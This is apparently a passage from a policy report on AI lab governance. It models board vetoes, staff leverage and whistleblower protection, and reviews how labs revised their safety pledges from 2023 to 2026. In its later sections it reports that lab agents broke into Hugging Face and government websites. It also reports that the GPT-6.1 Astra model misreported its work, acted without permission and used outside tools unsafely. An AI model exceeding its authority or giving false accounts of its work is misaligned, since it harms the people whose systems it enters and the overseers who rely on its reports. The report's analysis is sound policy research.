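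Believers in amoral drift can reasonably reply that the damage to OpenAI's mission came after the board lost. If the board had been able to enforce its decision, Altman would have gone, and the safety-minded researchers might have stayed. On this view, the board had too little power, since Microsoft and the staff could reverse its decision even though no investor could legally remove the directors. Attacking profits isn't a failure in itself, as Fried and Reiter accept, because a board that never costs investors money does little to protect the mission. The rest of Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from a dispute about ice cream, in which the directors' mistake hurt a large company but endangered no lives.

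Fried and Reiter's best argument against more insulation is that it would protect a bad decision as firmly as a good one. OpenAI's directors were willing to let the company collapse for reasons that outsiders still can't judge, and a higher K would have let them. Allowing a large majority of stockholders to dismiss the guardians handles this problem better than giving the guardians an absolute veto. Fried and Reiter argue that investors would hesitate to dismiss guardians who were plainly averting a disaster, because the public and the government would turn on the investors. They would use the vote against guardians who had become unreasonable. The threat of a vote would therefore restrain bad guardians more than good ones.

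That works when the danger is obvious. Most release decisions are harder, because the evidence is private and people inside the lab disagree about it. Investors could sincerely believe that a careful board was being unreasonable, and they would believe it more readily the more a release was worth to them. The threat of dismissal is then strongest when G is highest, as in Lohmann's model.

Neither side has much evidence, since Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine investors with guardians of this kind. They also argue that if one lab's guardians stop a profitable release, labs without guardians will rush to release similar products, so a veto at one or two companies may do the public little good.

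## Staff who can leave or speak out

OpenAI's directors lost their fight with the chief executive in November 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to leave with him. Staff with that much power might also be able to restrain the chief executive by working less hard, resigning, or telling outsiders what they know. The first two make an early release less worthwhile, and the third raises p in the condition G > p × F + K.

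### Why a selfish chief executive invests

*The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2009) models an ordinary company whose chief executive is about to retire and cares only about the cash they can take out first. Shareholders have no power over the chief executive, but a younger manager expects to inherit the job. The chief executive decides how much capital, k, to leave in the firm. The manager sees this decision, then chooses how much effort, s, to put into learning the business. That effort raises both this year's cash, which goes to the chief executive, and the value of the firm the manager will take over.

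In an invented example, a manager chooses effort s and the chief executive chooses how much capital k to leave behind. The firm will be worth 2√(ks) to the manager, this year's cash is 4√s, each unit of effort costs the manager 1, and nobody discounts the future. The manager does best by setting s = k. The chief executive anticipates this and chooses k to maximize 4√k − k.

| Capital left behind | Manager's effort | Cash this year | Chief executive keeps |
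|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The chief executive's best choice is to leave 4, earn 8 in cash and keep 4. Leaving nothing would earn nothing, because the manager would stop trying. The chief executive therefore invests in the future despite not caring about it.

The result depends on capital and effort being complements, meaning that more capital makes an extra unit of effort more valuable to the manager. Formally, ∂²V/∂s∂k must be positive, where V is the future value of the firm, s is effort and k is capital. If V were instead k + 2√s, the manager would still like to inherit more capital, but would put in an effort of 1 however much there was. The chief executive would then leave nothing and take 4.

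Acharya and colleagues describe the mechanism as an uncoordinated, even implicit, strike, in which the manager doesn't need to organise anything, complain to the board or threaten to resign. Acharya and colleagues also checked whether managers can realistically expect to run the firm one day. In data on large US companies, nearly 80 percent of new chief executives had been among the firm's other top executives the year before.

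### Staff who care about safety and staff who care about shares

Few engineers at an AI lab expect to run it, but many care what kind of lab it will be in a few years. Let k now stand for the lab's safety standing, meaning finished tests, working safeguards and a safety framework that leadership hasn't gutted. Each unit of k reduces leadership's private gain from releasing now by 1. Applying the model to safety is this report's own step, since Acharya and colleagues write about capital. As before, the model requires staff to work harder at a careful lab, not just prefer working at one.

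Suppose leadership gives up 9 to keep the whole safety framework. In the table above, leadership does better by trimming the framework to 4, because it is then left with 4 instead of 3. Staff who reduce their effort in proportion to each cut therefore end up with less than half a framework. If they instead treated any cut as the end of the framework and stopped trying, leadership would be left with 3 if it kept the whole framework and nothing if it cut any of it, so it would leave the framework alone. Labs usually amend their frameworks a few clauses at a time, which makes the proportionate response more likely.

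Staff have the most power when their work is most valuable. A board's veto, by contrast, is weakest when leadership has the most to gain. If a race with a rival doubles the cash that each level of effort brings in, leadership chooses 16 units of safety instead of 4. But a race also makes leadership lose more by waiting. If leadership loses 2 instead of 1 for each unit of safety, the two effects cancel and it chooses 4 units again.

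Staff often own shares in the lab too, and an early release may raise the value of those shares. Suppose a release under weaker rules brings leadership a private gain of G = 3, and staff effort equals the value staff put on the lab's future after the decision. Cash is still 4 times the square root of effort.

| | Staff who care most about safety | Staff who care most about their shares |
|---|---|---|
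| Value of the lab's future if leadership waits | 4 | 4 |
| Value of the lab's future if leadership releases early | 1 | 9 |
| Leadership's payoff from waiting | 8 | 8 |
| Leadership's payoff from releasing early | 4 + 3 = 7 | 12 + 3 = 15 |

Staff who care about safety reduce leadership's payoff from an early release by 4, which is enough to stop it. Staff who care about their shares raise that payoff by 4, so the same mechanism pushes leadership towards the release. If a lab employs both kinds and their efforts add up, leadership gains from an early release unless at least seven in eight staff care most about safety.

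There is little evidence on how many lab employees care about safety. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that one signer, the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang, guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier labs, which is far below seven in eight. People who didn't sign may still care about safety, but signing a petition is easier than working less hard on a product that will make you rich.

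Resignations can make an early release more likely. Suppose 90 percent of staff care most about safety, and together the staff reduce the payoff from an early release by 3.2, slightly more than the gain of 3. If a third of the safety-minded staff then resign over some earlier grievance, the remaining staff reduce the payoff by only 2, and the next early release goes ahead. Leadership has already absorbed the loss of the staff who left, so that loss doesn't deter it.

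OpenAI lost many of its safety staff. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left by May 2024, including two the company had reportedly fired. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control highly capable AI, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups.

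A resignation can do more if the person leaving explains why. For example, the attack on Hugging Face contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the resignation caught the attention of lawmakers. It worked by informing outsiders, since a lab can do without one researcher.

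### When leadership doesn't need its staff

Acharya and colleagues find that the mechanism fails at two extremes. If the chief executive does nearly all the work that earns this year's cash, the manager's effort hardly matters, so the chief executive has no reason to encourage it. If the manager does nearly all of it, the top job will add little to the firm, so what the manager learns now will be worth little later. The manager then has no reason to make the effort, whatever the chief executive leaves behind.

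The earlier example can include the chief executive's share of the work, δ (delta). Suppose the manager's future reward is proportional to δ and the manager's effect on current cash is proportional to 1 − δ. The chief executive then leaves 64 × δ² × (1 − δ)². This is 4 with an equal split, as before, but 2.8 when δ is 70 or 30 percent and only 0.5 when it is 90 or 10 percent.

The mechanism also fails if staff can easily take their skills elsewhere. A manager whose learning is worth as much to another firm will make the effort anyway, so the chief executive has no need to invest. Many AI researchers can get a good job at a rival lab, where what they have learned is still useful. For them, leaving is a more believable threat than working less hard. Leadership can also pay well for current work instead of offering a good future, although Acharya and colleagues think this is often difficult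 because the effort of learning is hard to specify in a contract.

AI now does more of the work inside labs, which could bring them closer to the first extreme. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a post that month, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

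If AI takes over a share a of what staff contribute, and works equally hard whatever leadership does about safety, then cash from staff effort falls to 4 × (1 − a) × √s, where s is leadership's investment in safety. Leadership then invests 4 × (1 − a)², which falls faster than the staff's share of the work. It invests 2.2 when a is 26 percent, 1 at 50 percent, and 0.04 at 90 percent.

But AI can also make the remaining human work more valuable. Anthropic says that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing code line by line. Losing an engineer's attention may hurt the lab more than it used to. If AI doubled the cash produced by each level of staff effort, instead of replacing that effort, leadership would leave 16.

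Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI still needs people to direct it. In late 2026 it does, so the people who choose research directions and check results probably have more leverage than before, while those who mostly wrote code have less. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months suggests that the first group may lose its leverage too. If it does, leadership will be able to ignore safety-minded staff, but a board will also have less to fear from a staff revolt like the one in 2023. The board could dismiss a chief executive and still have a working lab, provided it kept the computers.

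### How a report can expose the person who made it

Staff who can no longer slow the lab down still know things that outsiders don't. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing when the accused can punish the whistleblower. An agent may misbehave, a monitor sees it, and a principal can intervene but can't verify what the monitor says. In a lab, these could be leadership, an employee, and an overseer such as a regulator or a board committee.

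If the overseer acts only on reports, leadership can infer from any intervention it sees that someone talked. It can therefore threaten in advance to punish the employee for reporting, so an overseer who responds too readily to reports stops receiving them.

Suppose leadership gains 10 by skipping a safety test, and one employee knows about it. Leadership would lose 60 if there were an investigation. The employee values an investigation at 20 but would lose 50 by being out of a job. Leadership threatens to dismiss the employee if there is an investigation, although it would then lose another 40 from lost work, lawsuits and bad press.

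If the overseer investigates only after a report, the employee can expect 20 − 50 = −30 from reporting and 0 from keeping quiet. The employee therefore keeps quiet and nobody investigates. Leadership gains 10 and loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to carry it out.

Suppose the overseer also investigates some releases at random. The employee still keeps quiet, because reporting would turn a possible investigation into a certain one. But leadership can't tell a random check from one that followed a report, so it has to dismiss the employee after either one to keep its threat believable. Leadership therefore loses 60 + 40 = 100 from each random check.

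| Share of quiet releases that the overseer checks | Leadership's expected gain from skipping the test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | −10 |

If the overseer checks more than 10 percent of quiet releases, leadership does better by running the test. Leadership can't save money by dropping the threat, because the employee would then report and leadership would lose 60 for certain. If dismissals were free, the overseer would have to check more than 17 percent of releases to deter leadership. The employee's knowledge reduces the number of checks needed, even though the employee never reports, because leadership has to pay for the threat that keeps the employee quiet.

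The table's first row covers a hotline that triggers an inquiry only when somebody calls. Even if the hotline seems open to everybody, it may receive no calls, and the overseer can't tell from this whether the lab is behaving well or has frightened its staff. An anonymous caller is also easier to identify when only three people knew about a skipped test. To protect such callers, the overseer would have to look into the same kind of test regularly, whether or not anybody had complained.

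Outside evaluators who work inside a lab can provide this cover more easily, because they already ask many people about many things. A finding that Apollo Research draws from the lab's records needn't point to any one employee. But the cover disappears if leadership can see who talks to the evaluators and what they say. Leadership could then punish only the people who had talked, and it would again have no punishments to carry out if everybody kept quiet. The overseer would be back to checking 17 percent of releases.

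### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published a detailed report in late August. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor what AI systems are thinking.

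OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details in public.

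The researchers think that the stated reason was a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard walked him out of the building. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

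More details came out at the end of the month. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from 20 House Democrats. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had allowed Redwood to examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

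Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, which suggests the company tolerated some criticism. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November it signed an agreement giving METR and three other evaluators deeper access. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers did. Mowshowitz notes that it may have legal reasons for its silence. He also notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has credibly claimed the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board.

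The effect on other staff depends on what they believe, and a vague explanation leaves them to guess. The employee in the example gains 20 by speaking up and loses 50 if dismissed, so they speak up only if they think the chance of dismissal is below 40 percent. An employee who sees a 50 percent chance that the three lost their jobs for talking to outsiders will therefore keep quiet, even if OpenAI's account is true. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would let careful employees talk without guessing. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

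Internal warnings had already failed at least once. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. A warning only to leadership doesn't change p, since leadership already knows what it is doing.

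After the dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, suggested that people at the labs slow down on their own: "Take a long lunch, call your mom, call me!" She was at least half joking, but her suggestion is a fair description of Acharya and colleagues' implicit strike.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that these laws don't cover many of the risks that lab staff worry about, because those risks aren't illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter in June 2024.

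One of the 13 was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring. He stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned unless he signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused, before a Vox investigation led OpenAI to drop such clauses. An employee who needed the money and had less trust in journalists might well have signed.

California's SB 53 closes part of the gap. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees who reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with authority over them or the power to deal with the problem.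 This part of the law doesn't protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR or Redwood about a danger. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which has the same weaknesses as any hotline when few people know the secret.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific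 danger to the public.

Laws against retaliation are hard to use, because an employee has to show why the company dismissed them. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections were not a reason for the firing. Sayidali and colleagues think that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this.

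In the earlier example, the employee gains 20 by speaking up but loses 50. Suppose a court would fully compensate the loss if the employee won. They would then speak up only if they expected to win more than three times in five. If they expect to win only one case in five, their expected loss is still 40, which is more than the gain of 20, so they keep quiet.

A law can help even employees who are afraid to use it. If lawsuits and damages raised the cost to leadership of a dismissal from 40 to 140, leadership would lose more by carrying out its threat after every random check. The overseer would then need to check only a little over 5 percent of quiet releases, instead of 10 percent.

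## What labs did with their safety pledges, 2023 to 2026

Labs have published safety pledges since 2023, so their record can now be compared with what the formal models predict. If rivals keep raising the gain from an early release, and lost trust is the main penalty for breaking a pledge, the models predict that labs will loosen their pledges over time and prefer to do it quietly. They also predict that labs will hold back an AI system mainly when outsiders are likely to notice a breach and penalize it.

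### How the promises changed on paper

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version still available of the safety frameworks from the 12 developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Seven had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new in 12 of their revisions, which produced 710 entries.

A commitment is any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, from "we will" to "we may". A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

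Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to every 12, and its change log mentioned "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu coded this change as partly announced because the log mentioned the schedule but not that reviews would be less frequent. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its framework kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and none of the 12 items in its change log mentioned this, so Zhu coded the change as silent.

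| Company | Revisions traced | Commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

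Companies loosened 75 percent of the existing commitments they changed. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of those made a framework stricter, the share of changes that loosened one would be 48 percent. The 75 percent also includes 54 commitments that became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which Zhu counted as weakened. Excluding those 54 commitments lowers the figure to 70 percent.

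In the eight revisions that companies published with an account of the changes, they did not clearly announce 64 percent of material changes and did not mention 30 percent even in general terms. They failed to clearly announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. They left out both kinds entirely about equally often (33 and 30 percent), but they more often described weakenings vaguely. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

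In the earlier example about trust, a lab kept its pledge as long as the gain from breaking it was no more than 90, provided everybody noticed a breach. If people learned that a pledge had been weakened only from the companies themselves, that limit would fall to 27 on the stricter measure and 61 on the looser one. In practice, outsiders detect somewhat more, because groups such as the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, log edits that companies don't announce.

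Zhu's finding about the direction of the changes is more reliable than the figures on how often companies didn't mention them. Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually. Three new runs of the same model gave consistent results, but these often differed from Zhu's coding of what a company had announced, so Zhu re-examined 249 entries. This and a further review cut the share of changes with no mention at all from 53 to 30 percent, while the stricter figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

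Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. They nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. Their agreement with Zhu on what companies had announced was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Only Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, checked the coding by hand.

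The method measures the wording of pledges, not what labs did. It weights a promise to pause training the same as a promise to hold a meeting, and it doesn't distinguish a retreat from a correction. For example, it counts Anthropic's longer interval between tests as a weakening even if rushed tests were worse.

The study includes early data on California's SB 53, which has required large labs since January 2026 to justify material changes to their frameworks. Companies didn't clearly announce 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction.

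### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each scored every item separately, agreed on 76 percent of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

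The average score was 54 percent, and the range was from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent instead, but this can't be right if 11 companies have no points and none has all three.)

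A company that scored zero may still have kept its pledge, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Labs have a commercial interest in protecting their model weights, which are their most valuable product, and good reasons not to disclose their security measures. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because half the companies make no such models and passed by default.

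The scores fit the idea that companies keep promises that benefit them commercially. All 16 published what their models can do, which also advertises their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government. But the study can't show that the pledge changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments before they signed.

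### Risk officers and boards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

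The gap between the median framework, which scored 20 percent, and one that copied the best available provisions, which would have scored 75, was widest on governance. Eight of the 12 companies had no executive responsible for risk, so the median score on that criterion was zero. Only Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Officer, scored well (75 percent), and it was unclear whether this officer makes decisions or challenges them. On board oversight of risk, OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 percent, Anthropic scored 25, and the other nine scored 10 or less. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

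The novelty of AI doesn't explain why labs lack risk officers and board committees, since other industries have had both for decades. The delegation models offer one explanation, which is that leaders gain nothing from a body that can refuse them unless they want others to believe their promises. A simpler explanation is that some companies have these officers and committees but didn't mention them in their frameworks.

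The scores measure what a framework contains, not whether it works. OpenAI earned 90 percent for a board committee that can review and reverse decisions, but the score doesn't measure how hard it would be for leadership to overrule or replace the committee. xAI earned 75 percent for promising to publish information about risks, although it had released Grok 4 without the usual report on test results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also scored the Anthropic policy in force before February 2026, so the top score is for a policy the company has since replaced.

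### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Zhu quotes the successive versions side by side, and they show that Anthropic weakened this commitment in two stages. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and didn't mention this in its change log. The policy still included a narrower promise that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was in place.

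Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, also removed the narrower promise and a promise to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will still delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

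In the release race, a lab gains least from going first when no rival is close. The new promise therefore applies only while Anthropic has little to lose by waiting. Anthropic will probably keep it, but the promise is unlikely to stop a release that Anthropic badly wants.

This time Anthropic announced the main change. It wrote that it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached higher danger levels. Stelling and colleagues contrast this public reasoning with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision and found that Anthropic had clearly announced only 28 of them in its account of about 14,000 words.

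Kaplan argued that holding back alone achieves little while rivals carry on. Gallagher reports another reason for Anthropic's policy change in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical article from the Midas Project. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

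Karnofsky's reason, which is separate from the race, is that a milder promise can lead a lab to interpret its tests more honestly. As an invented example, suppose a test for a dangerous ability gives an ambiguous result. If the lab decides that the model has the ability, it must pause and loses 100. If it decides otherwise, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody later proves it wrong and it loses 150, so its expected loss is 30. The lab does better by reading the result as reassuring. If a positive result required only extra safeguards, with a loss of 20, the lab would do better to admit that the model has the ability.

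Outside testers could solve the same problem without weakening the promise. If they raised the chance of exposure to 70 percent, the expected loss from a convenient reading would be 105, and the lab would accept the pause. Anthropic could have offered outside testing, though a lab that paused alone would still have lost ground to its rivals.

Anthropic dropped the pledge before its models reached the higher levels of danger, which fits the unravelling argument. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on returns. But an honest lab might also change a rule early to avoid breaking it later.

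The constraints meant to keep Anthropic from changing its policy did little. Under the previous version, changes required the board's approval and consultation with the trust, but outsiders can't tell whether the directors agreed with this change or expected to lose a fight over it. SB 53 didn't forbid the change. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that framework as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Customers didn't visibly turn away from Anthropic. A week after version 3.0 came out, during the dispute over the Pentagon contract, Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Either few users cared about the pause commitment, or they cared much more about surveillance and weapons.

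Anthropic may simply have changed its mind about whether pausing while other labs continue reduces risk, as Kaplan's defence of the change suggests. In autumn 2026, although its policy did not promise a pause, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next models by two months. This is some evidence for that explanation, because a company that only wanted freedom to race would have been less likely to delay, although the whole industry was under scrutiny by then.

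### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the most precise promise of the three and broke it fastest. Its framework of 20 August 2025 said that it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, one week later with a score of 71.9 percent.

xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A benchmark for honesty in conversation may indeed reveal little about a tool for writing software, but Gallagher replies that a model that runs its own computer commands is, if anything, more dangerous when it deceives people. The framework described the limit as its criterion for deploying systems and, in the wording that Zhu quotes, made no exception for coding models. If xAI thought the limit suited only chatbots, it could have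 said so when it wrote the framework a week earlier.

Reputation was the only constraint in this case, because SB 53 was not yet in force and nobody had a clear right under the framework to block a release. xAI had already missed its own deadline for the framework by six months. It had also removed the capability limits in its February draft after releasing a model that exceeded them in cyberattack tests. In the trust model, a lab with that history has little reputation to lose, so it will break a promise for even a modest gain.

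xAI's next move is harder to interpret. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. The limit may have made the company work on honesty until the model passed, or the company may have trained the model to do well on the test without making it more honest elsewhere. A score that close to the line suggests that somebody at xAI was watching the number, so the promise may have had some effect even after the breach.

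xAI's framework still included its numerical limit in December 2025. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it judges whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety. Zhu found no published account of the revision. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, and a numerical limit is the easiest kind of promise for an attorney general to enforce. The change therefore fits the prediction that labs will replace precise pledges with vague ones when breaking them starts to have serious consequences. But xAI may also have decided that one benchmark was a poor measure of danger, or rewritten the document to suit European rules, whose term "systemic risk" appears in the new text.

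### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

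Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. Jain described a trade-off between a model that stays within its instructions and one that gives up at every obstacle (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI's published pledge doesn't fully explain its decision to hold a model back over honesty. The Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers, and dishonesty towards users isn't one of them. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that misreports its work to a customer falls well below that, although OpenAI's wider safety work covers lesser harms, according to the framework. In August, OpenAI had also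 called the framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI had not published a numerical limit on dishonesty, whereas xAI had published one and exceeded it.

A simple race model predicts that OpenAI would release the model, since Anthropic was competing for the same software developers and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. Penalties may explain why it didn't. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the Australian government and the United Nations had since found that its agents had got into their websites. *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that three days before the announcement, Sam Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would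 have liked" in disclosing incidents. Journalists and officials were watching for the next failure. In June, the government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that it could take a product off the market.

In the original example, an early release was worth 100 to leadership, and the expected penalty was 0.5 × 150 = 75. If the scandal raised the chance of being noticed to 90 percent, the expected penalty would be 135, and leadership would wait. Leadership might also wait if the model was worth less than OpenAI had hoped. Programmers don't want an assistant that lies about whether it ran the tests, and OpenAI expected its future models to be more capable. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If these factors cut the gain from 100 to 40, leadership would wait even if the chance of being noticed were still 50 percent.

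New information about risk explains OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as well as fear of regulators does. The summer's incidents had taught OpenAI what agents do when they push past their instructions, and Astra was worse than its predecessor in this respect. In a policy statement, OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution" and supports international agreement on when development should slow or stop. A company that believed this would have shelved the model without any fear of a fine, though one afraid of regulators would have published the same statement.

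Staff may also have mattered, since researchers raised the concerns and leadership listened. The model of internal governance predicts this when staff care about safety and leadership needs them. But days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, which is hard to reconcile with a leadership anxious to keep such people happy.

### Why three episodes can't settle it

The best available comparison is between two decisions by OpenAI. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards in question applied only to models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler,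 a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity in the text. Seven months later, under the same published framework, OpenAI abandoned a finished model because of concerns about honesty.

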